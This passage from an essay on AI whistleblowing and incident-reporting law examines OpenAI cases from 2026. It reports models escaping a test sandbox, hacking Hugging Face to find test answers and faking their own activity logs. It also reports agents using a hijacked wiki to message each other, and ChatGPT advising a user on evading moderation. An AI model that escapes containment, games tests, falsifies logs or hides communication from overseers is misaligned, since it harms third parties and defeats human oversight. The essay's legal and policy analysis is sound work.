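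An outside safety group, such as METR, may be the only recipient of a report able to check a technical claim about a frontier model. It can tell a developer that she has misread her results before she alarms anyone else. But it cannot force a company to act, and it may depend on that company for access to the models it studies, which gives it a reason to avoid conflict. Very few laws protect an employee who gives such a group confidential information.

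The press is the fastest way to warn the public and often the most effective way to get a company to act. Microsoft had known about Jones's concerns for three months when reporters wrote about them, and it then blocked the prompts within days. The letter to the FTC arrived at the same time, so the reporting may not have been the only cause. But once a developer has spoken to a journalist, she cannot choose which details appear or easily withdraw a mistake. She should therefore usually go to the press only when the officials responsible have failed to act, when no official is responsible, or when people need a warning sooner than an official can give it.

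### Trade secrets and dangerous details

What the tester tells an outsider matters as much as whom she tells. The public has a strong claim to know that a product it uses is dangerous and how to avoid the danger, but a much weaker claim to know how the company trained the model. She can easily warn people about the dosing error and explain how to avoid harm without revealing the company's secrets.

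Delmas (2015) takes a similar position on people who leak government secrets. She thinks taking and publishing such information is wrong by default, but can be justified if the public ought to know it and the leaker is careful about what to take and how to reveal it. The comparison with companies is imperfect because a government can claim to keep secrets on behalf of its voters, while a company mostly keeps them for its owners. The case against disclosure is therefore weaker when the secret is only commercial.

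It can be stronger when the details are dangerous. Nobody can use the dosing error as a weapon, so publishing it does no harm. But suppose a developer finds a sequence of prompts that gets a model to give instructions for making a pathogen, and the company refuses to fix it. A journalist needs to know that the flaw exists, that the company knows about it and that an expert has confirmed it. Only the regulator, or whoever else can test a fix, needs the prompts.

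Disclosures are hardest when the trade secret is itself the danger. On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concern that it made the model harder to monitor. People outside the company have good reason to ask whether the strongest models are becoming harder to supervise, but OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep the technique private. Publication can also set back safety work. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source and write that the article undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor.

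Since 2016, a US federal statute has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. It doesn't protect someone who reports conduct that is dangerous but legal.

### The Right to Warn letter and OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, a contract could deter OpenAI's staff from warning the public even after they had left. When people resigned, the company asked them to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, would not sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After journalists reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them from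 its exit documents and released most former employees from the promise. It maintained that it had never taken anyone's vested shares.

The terms could deter employees from speaking out even if OpenAI never enforced them. An employee who spoke out might lose most of her savings, and because the agreement also forbade her to mention that it existed, other people couldn't see the pressure she was under. Senator Grassley wrote to Sam Altman that year about allegations that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive.

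In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection didn't help them because it covers illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

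- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial punishment for it;
- an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- freedom for staff to raise them publicly too, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

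The fourth principle goes further than the ACM code, which allows people to disclose confidential information only to appropriate authorities. But the signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company has one, which is close to De George's third condition, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily when they report. Companies have since met parts of the second principle by setting up internal reporting lines, which California now requires the largest developers to have, but the fourth principle remains mostly a request.

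### OpenAI's dismissals in January and October 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower laws, treat the case as part of a pattern but concede that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation.

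The timing is somewhat suspicious, but it is weak evidence on its own. An executive whose job is to question products will object to something in most months, so a dismissal for any reason is likely to come soon after an objection. Outsiders have not seen the complaint against her, the evidence for it or the company's investigation. She had raised her concerns inside the company, so if OpenAI did punish her for them, it punished her for taking the step that the professional codes and De George's theory require first.

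The October case is better documented, mostly by the employees who were dismissed. On 1 October reporters learned that OpenAI had fired three safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate how its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes.

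OpenAI told CBS News that three researchers it had dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). On 9 October OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

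The researchers answered with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and with posts of their own. Each described a different reason:

| Person | Reason, as the researcher understood it | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, which OpenAI told him in conversation and not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation |
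| Wang | She had access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting. She asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |
| Balesni | Putting safety before the company's near-term interests | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

OpenAI has not published its specific reasons. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI described several clear violations by the three researchers but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. The public does not know what information was involved, who received it, or which written rule was in force when they shared it. The researchers also mention a rumour about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

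Both sides could be largely truthful, because a company can have a clear general policy on sensitive information while its staff reasonably believe that an unusual investigation has changed what the policy allows. Whether dismissal was fair would then depend on facts that only OpenAI has, such as whether anyone had warned the staff. Wang's account is the easiest to check, because her requests to the IT department and her message to the executive should be in writing.

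These were not ordinary cases of whistleblowing either, because OpenAI had invited METR in and none of the three dismissed employees claims to have told METR about a danger the company was hiding. The dismissals matter for external reporting mainly because they affect the staff who remain. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal last month can now end in sudden dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. A researcher who sees three colleagues lose their jobs for unexplained reasons may stop answering an auditor's questions fully, even if all three had broken the rules.

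The researchers ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could do this without conceding anything about the dismissals. On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees, which would be of little use if staff were afraid to talk to the evaluators.

### What the law protects

Laws against retaliation reduce what a developer risks by speaking. They also affect her moral position. On De George's theory a report becomes a duty only at a reasonable cost, so a law that protects her job makes the duty apply to more people. Protection is patchy in the United States and broader in the European Union:

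| Law | Dangers it covers | Recipients it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the act | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York labour law | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | In force |
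| EU Whistleblower Directive | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | The employer, authorities and, in some cases, the public | Covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Breaches of federal law, and substantial and specific dangers from AI | Federal officials, Congress and managers | Bill |

SB 53 limits both who is protected and what they can report. Its main protection, in section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, applies to employees of frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a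 catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to the employees it covers. It forbids contracts and policies that prevent a protected disclosure, so an agreement like OpenAI's old one could not lawfully silence a safety researcher who went to the Attorney General. It also eases the employee's burden of proof. Once she shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

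SB 53 does not clearly cover either of OpenAI's dismissals. An adult mode for ChatGPT could harm children, but hardly in the ways the act lists, so an executive who objected to it would probably need protection from another law. Korbak and Balesni worked on risks much closer to the act's definition. But section 1107.1 protects disclosures only to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague, so it would not protect a disclosure to METR, however serious the danger. Any concerns they raised with their managers might qualify.

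The EU's directive protects more people, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. They must have had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it, and they may go straight to an authority without first telling the company. If the company then punishes them, it has to prove that it acted for another reason. The directive protects a disclosure to the press in three situations: when earlier reports brought no appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months; when the danger to the public is imminent or obvious; and when going to an authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to get the breach dealt with. The dosing error would fit the second situation well. Someone who meets the conditions may also reveal trade secrets if she reasonably believes this is necessary to expose the breach.

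The EU rules still cover only reports about breaches of law. They define a breach broadly, to include acts that defeat a rule's purpose without breaking it, but they don't cover a danger that no listed EU law addresses. By postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, the EU has also postponed the date from which staff can report a failure to meet them as a breach. A European tester of the medicine chatbot would probably still be protected, because the directive also covers product safety law, including the rules on medical devices. An engineer in San Francisco can report to the EU's AI Office, which opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025, but if she were fired for it, a European court would find it hard to get her reinstated.

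### Lawful but dangerous conduct

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal law protects government employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger, though the Federal Circuit's decision in the Chambers case shows how hard that standard can be to meet. Sayidali and colleagues explain that for everyone else, federal protection depends on the kind of wrongdoing reported, and that most states protect only reports of lawbreaking, with New York as the exception they name.

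The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the gap in legal protection. Suppose an OpenAI employee had realised beforehand that a model might escape from its test environment, and had warned a government body. It is unclear whether any law would have protected her, because running a risky test may not break any rule. In California, she would have had to connect the test to a possible catastrophe, and expecting a costly break-in at one other company would not have been enough.

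The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close much of this gap. It would cover private-sector employees who report a substantial and specific danger from AI to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists, and companies could not use a clause signed in advance to force them into private arbitration. The last action listed for the bill is its referral to the U.S. Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions.

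In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate version had passed only in the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The amendment will take effect only if both chambers keep it in the final text. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

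Even if the amendment passes, it will not cover some disclosures. The list of protected recipients in Grassley's bill does not include journalists or outside safety groups, so an employee who spoke to them would still risk retaliation. A report of a serious danger may also fail the test if the danger is hard to specify. This would affect many who signed the Right to Warn letter, because they feared what future models might do and could not point to a specific injury that a particular product was about to cause.

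Until Congress acts, an American developer outside New York has little protection if she reports a danger that is lawful and below California's threshold. The result can be arbitrary, because the tester's protection may depend on how the chatbot is classified, even though the child gets the same double dose either way. California has a general law that protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. If the chatbot counts as a medical device, selling it with a known dosing fault is probably a breach, and she has a good claim. If it counts as a general information service, she may have none. She would need a lawyer to find out which applies.

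## What the law requires companies to report to authorities

Once the medicine chatbot is on sale with its dosing error, the company may have a legal duty to report the error to an authority, whatever the tester decides to do. Staff who write such a report are doing their jobs, so they usually risk much less than a whistleblower. A reporting law also has to be more definite than a professional code, because it must specify who reports, which events count, which authority receives the report, when it is due, and the fine for not reporting.

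### Consumer products as a comparison

Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report certain product hazards to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency. They must report when their information reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The report is due within 24 hours, although a company unsure whether it must report may normally take up to ten working days to investigate. Fines can exceed $17 million for a related series of violations.

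The duty to report applies even if no one has been injured. For example, a company that discovers its baby monitor can overheat has to report the fault even if none of the monitors has caught fire.

Congress wrote the act for physical goods, so it probably doesn't cover a chatbot. But if the medicine chatbot counts as a medical device, a similar US Food and Drug Administration rule applies. The maker must report a malfunction, usually within 30 days, if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The dosing error would probably meet that standard even if no child had yet taken a double dose.

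### The new laws for AI

California, New York and the European Union have each passed reporting laws for AI. Most of the rules apply only to the most powerful models.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
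| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
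| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or less for deaths and the gravest disruptions | Set by member states | Little practical effect before December 2027 |

In California, frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds:

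- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

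As in the act's whistleblower rules, a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage. The dosing error falls far below that threshold, so it would not be reportable even if a frontier developer made the chatbot.

Developers file a short report on a state form, which must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. When death or serious injury is imminent, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, so an employee who thinks her company has wrongly failed to report an incident can report it herself.

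Two features of SB 53 weaken it. Every frontier developer has to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty for failing to. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. There is a good reason for the exemption, since a report may describe an unfixed security hole, but it means the public will see only anonymised annual summaries, which the state must produce from January 2027.

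New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that the act borrows many of California's definitions. California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a company that delays reaching a conclusion might argue that it hasn't discovered anything yet. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, which is close to the software engineering code's standard for disclosing a danger. New York will therefore get reports sooner than California, but mostly about the same narrow set of events. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can add requirements by regulation.

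Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes the European Union's reporting duty for AI models from its duty for AI systems. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The company that develops such a system, or substantially modifies it, must report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority (DLA Piper, 2025). A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't have to involve a loss of control over the system. Article 73 can have little effect before December 2027, when the first of the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

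Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice does. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, companies that sign the code have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They have ten days to report a death and two to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that companies must report such a disruption even if they only reasonably suspect that the model caused it.

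According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, much as a data breach notice doesn't automatically lead to a penalty under EU privacy law. The paper adds that nobody yet knows whether this will hold in practice. A company's lawyers may worry that a report will be used against it.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would decide which models the law covers and report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

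### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how good they were at hacking. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers. It ran them in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet, but they got out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, according to an investigation by METR, the outside evaluator.

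At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was plainly right under most of the statute's definition. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody had died or been injured. The models had carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, one kind of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic, but nobody has suggested that the damage came close to $1 billion.

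The clause on deception is harder to apply. It has an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and no other clause contains this exception. Press accounts describe a broader one. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes the law as covering only incidents outside an evaluation. But OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exception may well not apply if the agents faked their logs to get around its monitoring. The state would then have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Models that escape, conceal their activity and attack a third party to do well in a test are fairly good evidence of one, but the statute sets no threshold for "materially". OpenAI could have reported the break-in under this clause to be safe, but it isn't clear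 that the law required it to.

The public learned of the break-in from the two companies. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI then said publicly that its models were responsible. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, so officials may have known about the break-in. But SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face or the public even if the break-in had qualified. California's older data breach law does require hacked companies to disclose breaches, as KQED notes.

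Outsiders also depended on OpenAI for what they learned afterwards. The company let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. A regulator with the power to demand documents would not have had to accept those terms. California's Attorney General has since announced his own investigation.

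### What OpenAI told the European Union

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It did not report a May episode in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed that episode in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation.

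Accounts conflict about whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. TNW, citing Reuters, reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving a report about the wiki. Euractiv said on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. If there was a report, the Commission has not revealed when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the standard of "without undue delay".

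The Hugging Face report may not be a reliable precedent. TNW points out that Article 55's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this break-in was reportable but that future ones may not be. A plausible reason is that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting the break-in.

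The AI Office is now testing the limits of its powers. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that it sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had got into the systems of three other organisations without permission. The Office was not satisfied with the documents the two companies had already volunteered. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the testing of models at all, because it exempts research. If they are right, the Act misses any damage a model does before its release, a gap that California's law has for a different reason.

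### What a professional code would have asked

Professional codes make no exception for tests, and their duties apply without a minimum number of injuries. ACM's principle 1.2 covers any sign of a system risk that might cause harm, so an engineer who noticed in May that agents were behaving irregularly should have reported it inside the company. Clause 1.03 of the software engineering code required whoever approved the isolated environment to have a well-founded belief that it was safe, and switching off the models' safety filters made that belief harder to justify.

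Once an engineer had reason to think that the models could reach other companies' systems, the danger no longer concerned only OpenAI. IEEE's code requires members to disclose such dangers promptly, and the software engineering code requires disclosure to "appropriate persons or authorities". The most appropriate person was probably someone at Hugging Face, whose staff needed to know where the attack came from and what the models had been looking for.

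So the codes required disclosure of a danger that SB 53 arguably allowed OpenAI to withhold. But the codes are much easier to ignore, because they set no deadline and carry no penalty for engineers who do not belong to the societies.

There is a reasonable case for a high legal threshold. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. If companies had to report every odd test result, officials would struggle to find the serious ones, and companies might look less hard for faults.

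But this argument supports leaving out trivial incidents, and a model that escapes and breaks into another company isn't trivial. The report would take a page or so and stay confidential. Most of SB 53's definition applies only after an injury or a catastrophe, when it is too late to prevent the harm, whereas the consumer product law requires a warning beforehand. Since the break-in, OpenAI's leaders have called for SB 53 to be strengthened. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

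Another part of SB 53 might help in the meantime. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company that reported honestly after July would presumably mention a containment failure in its summary. But the state would learn of the failure only if the company had assessed the risk, and possibly months later.

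### The Tumbler Ridge account

Before the Hugging Face case, in which the danger came from OpenAI's own models, the company had faced a danger from one of its users. In June 2025 its automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenes of gun violence. Staff discussed whether to tell the police, but the company closed the account without telling them. The user later opened another. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and stepbrother at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

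Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI in California, and the province of British Columbia has joined them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the survivors and families allege that in June 2025 the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", an internal safety team recommended sending the chats to the police, and company leaders vetoed this to protect OpenAI's reputation. In the suits filed in September, the plaintiffs allege that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision. British Columbia also alleges that leaders rejected an internal recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

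No court has ruled on these allegations. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and denied that the company's investigators report to him. He also rejected the claim that the people making these decisions don't put safety first.

OpenAI, however, says it did not tell the police because the chats did not meet its threshold for a referral. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes that threshold as evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. OpenAI's account and the lawsuits' account could both be partly true. Reviewers may have recommended a referral because the chats frightened them, and whoever made the decision may have refused because the rule required an immediate risk. In that case the lawsuits would be wrong about the motive, but the families could still object to the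 rule.

The word "immediate" narrowed the threshold considerably. The attack came about eight months after OpenAI closed the account, so the company may have applied its threshold correctly and still missed a real danger. Sam Altman later wrote in a letter to the community that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. OpenAI denies that the law required a warning, and the apology is not an admission that it did.

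### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

American law generally does not require people to warn a stranger that someone else may attack them. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned him, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

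Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes that a patient is a serious danger to an identifiable person, or who ought to have concluded this, must take reasonable care to protect that person from violence. California later wrote this duty into statute, and therapists there can meet it by making reasonable efforts to notify the potential victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that now impose such a duty and 17 that allow therapists to warn but don't require it.

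The therapist's duty depends on both what she knows and her relationship with the patient. A stranger who overhears a threat in a café may know just as much but normally has no such duty, because the stranger has no such relationship.

In a court filing that became public on 7 December 2026, OpenAI denied that it has the same "special duty to warn" as a therapist whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. The filing, which asks the court to dismiss the lawsuits, had been with the court for weeks in redacted form, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The reasoning seems to go as follows:

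1. Nobody has a general duty to warn others about a third person's violence.
2. *Tarasoff* makes an exception for a therapist whose patient threatens someone identifiable.
3. OpenAI was not the user's therapist.
4. It therefore had no legal duty to warn the police about her.

OpenAI has made much the same argument about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it told a court in Florida that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

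The argument is strong as a reading of *Tarasoff*. Company reviewers don't treat users, may never speak to them, and have no clinical training in predicting violence, which even therapists do badly. There may also be no identifiable victim. Public reports describe scenes of gun violence in the 2025 chats but don't establish that the user named anyone. Quotations from the chats may settle whether the user did. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that on 3 December the judge refused to keep these quotations sealed, apart from narrow redactions.

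The argument is a weaker reason for courts to leave the law unchanged. Lior thinks they could extend *Tarasoff*, because its principle concerns special knowledge about a dangerous person for whom one has some responsibility. OpenAI had such knowledge, since its system had flagged the chats, people had read them, and the company had thought them serious enough to close the account. It also provided the user with a service that it could withdraw. Chatbot companies have usually promised much less confidentiality than therapists, who must break a strong promise to give a warning.

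OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, and that the plaintiffs quote the chats selectively. These figures are relevant to the separate claim that ChatGPT helped her. They give little support to the claim that nobody had reason to warn the police, since 1,800 refusals could equally be a sign that someone should have looked more closely.

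### The privacy case against wide reporting

A duty to report every user who seems dangerous would mostly affect harmless people. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning attacks. An automated filter that catches 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would flag 450 attackers and about 50,000 harmless people. If the company reported every flagged account to the police, they would receive about 111 false reports for each true one.

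Many of the 50,000 would be frightened teenagers, novelists or people in a bad temper. Armed police would visit some of them because of something they had typed in private. Users who knew this could happen might stop confiding in the chatbot, including people it could have persuaded to see a doctor. The police might also miss the true reports among the false ones.

A wide duty would give companies bad incentives too. Lior warns that it might encourage them to monitor everyone, which would give governments access to sensitive conversations that they could misuse. It might also lead companies to monitor less, because a company that is liable only for what it knows has a reason to stop looking. Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate blindness, but a company could still reduce its monitoring and call this respect for privacy.

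These are good arguments against reporting every automated flag, but they are much weaker against reporting some users after trained people have reviewed the chats. Suppose reviewers in the example discard 99 per cent of the false flags and keep 90 per cent of the true ones. The police would receive 405 true reports and about 500 false ones. A police force could reasonably want these reports despite the many mistakes. The benefit depends on how accurate the reviewers are, and no company has published figures that would let outsiders check this.

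Lior favours a narrow duty of this kind, limited to conversations that automated systems have already flagged. It would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, because people at OpenAI had reviewed the flag. A narrow duty could also cover risks that are serious but not immediate. The company could ask a threat assessment specialist to look at the account, and tell the police only if the specialist shares the concern.

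### Dangerous systems and dangerous users

A company should require better evidence before it names a user to the police than before it tells a regulator about its own product. If it wrongly reports that its model escaped from a test, the company suffers some embarrassment and loses staff time, but the report need not mention any customer. Wrongly reporting a user harms someone who doesn't know about the report and can't answer it.

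The two cases also differ in the source of the danger. OpenAI built and ran the models that broke into Hugging Face, so it owed the victims an explanation, as a driver does after a crash. If ChatGPT did nothing to help the Tumbler Ridge attacker, OpenAI was closer to a witness, but the plaintiffs allege that the company aided and abetted her.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Tumbler Ridge case partly concerns a weakness in its system, because a user it had banned for describing violence was able to open a second account. The magazine Mother Jones also reported that ChatGPT had advised the user on how to avoid OpenAI's moderation. A developer who discovered either weakness could report it to managers or a regulator without identifying any user, so the privacy argument against referrals is no reason to keep quiet about it.

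The professional codes are mostly about systems. ACM's principle 1.2 concerns signs of "system risks", and clause 1.04 of the software engineering code covers dangers associated with software. An engineer could stretch either to cover someone who uses software to plan a killing, but neither helps her judge whether that person intends to do it. Under ACM's code, she should also respect users' privacy. The code's confidentiality exception for evidence of lawbreaking may not cover violent fantasies that break no law.

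A reviewer who thought in June 2025 that the user was planning an attack would therefore have had to rely more on ordinary morality. She knew something that the police and the school did not, and a warning might have saved lives. If she reasonably believed that the danger was serious, she had good reason to press for a referral even though the attack was not imminent. If her managers refused, the case for going to the police on her own would have been weaker than it is for the tester of the medicine chatbot, because the tester can show anyone a double dose, while the reviewer could offer only her judgement of a stranger. She should at least have asked someone trained to assess threats for a second opinion, and gone outside the company only if that person agreed and nobody would act.

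In both cases the law required less than a careful professional would have done, but the gap is easier to close in the Hugging Face case. SB 53 was not yet in force when OpenAI flagged the account, and even the shooting would not have met its threshold for a catastrophe. The eight deaths and 27 injuries were fewer than the 51 the law requires, and the attack did not involve any of the kinds of model behaviour it lists. Lawmakers could make escapes like the one in July reportable, with little effect on anyone's privacy, by adding a clause about models that gain unauthorised access to other people's systems. Lowering the threshold for reporting dangerous users would lead to more innocent people being reported to the police, so lawmakers would also have to decide who reviews the chats, what training the reviewers need, and how someone can challenge a mistaken report.

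## Whether codes and licences change what developers do

Professional codes hold developers to a higher standard than the law does, but they protect the public only if they change what developers do. Most research on this measures what people say they would do. It provides little evidence that reading a code makes a difference, and somewhat stronger evidence that enforcing one does.

### An experiment with the ACM code

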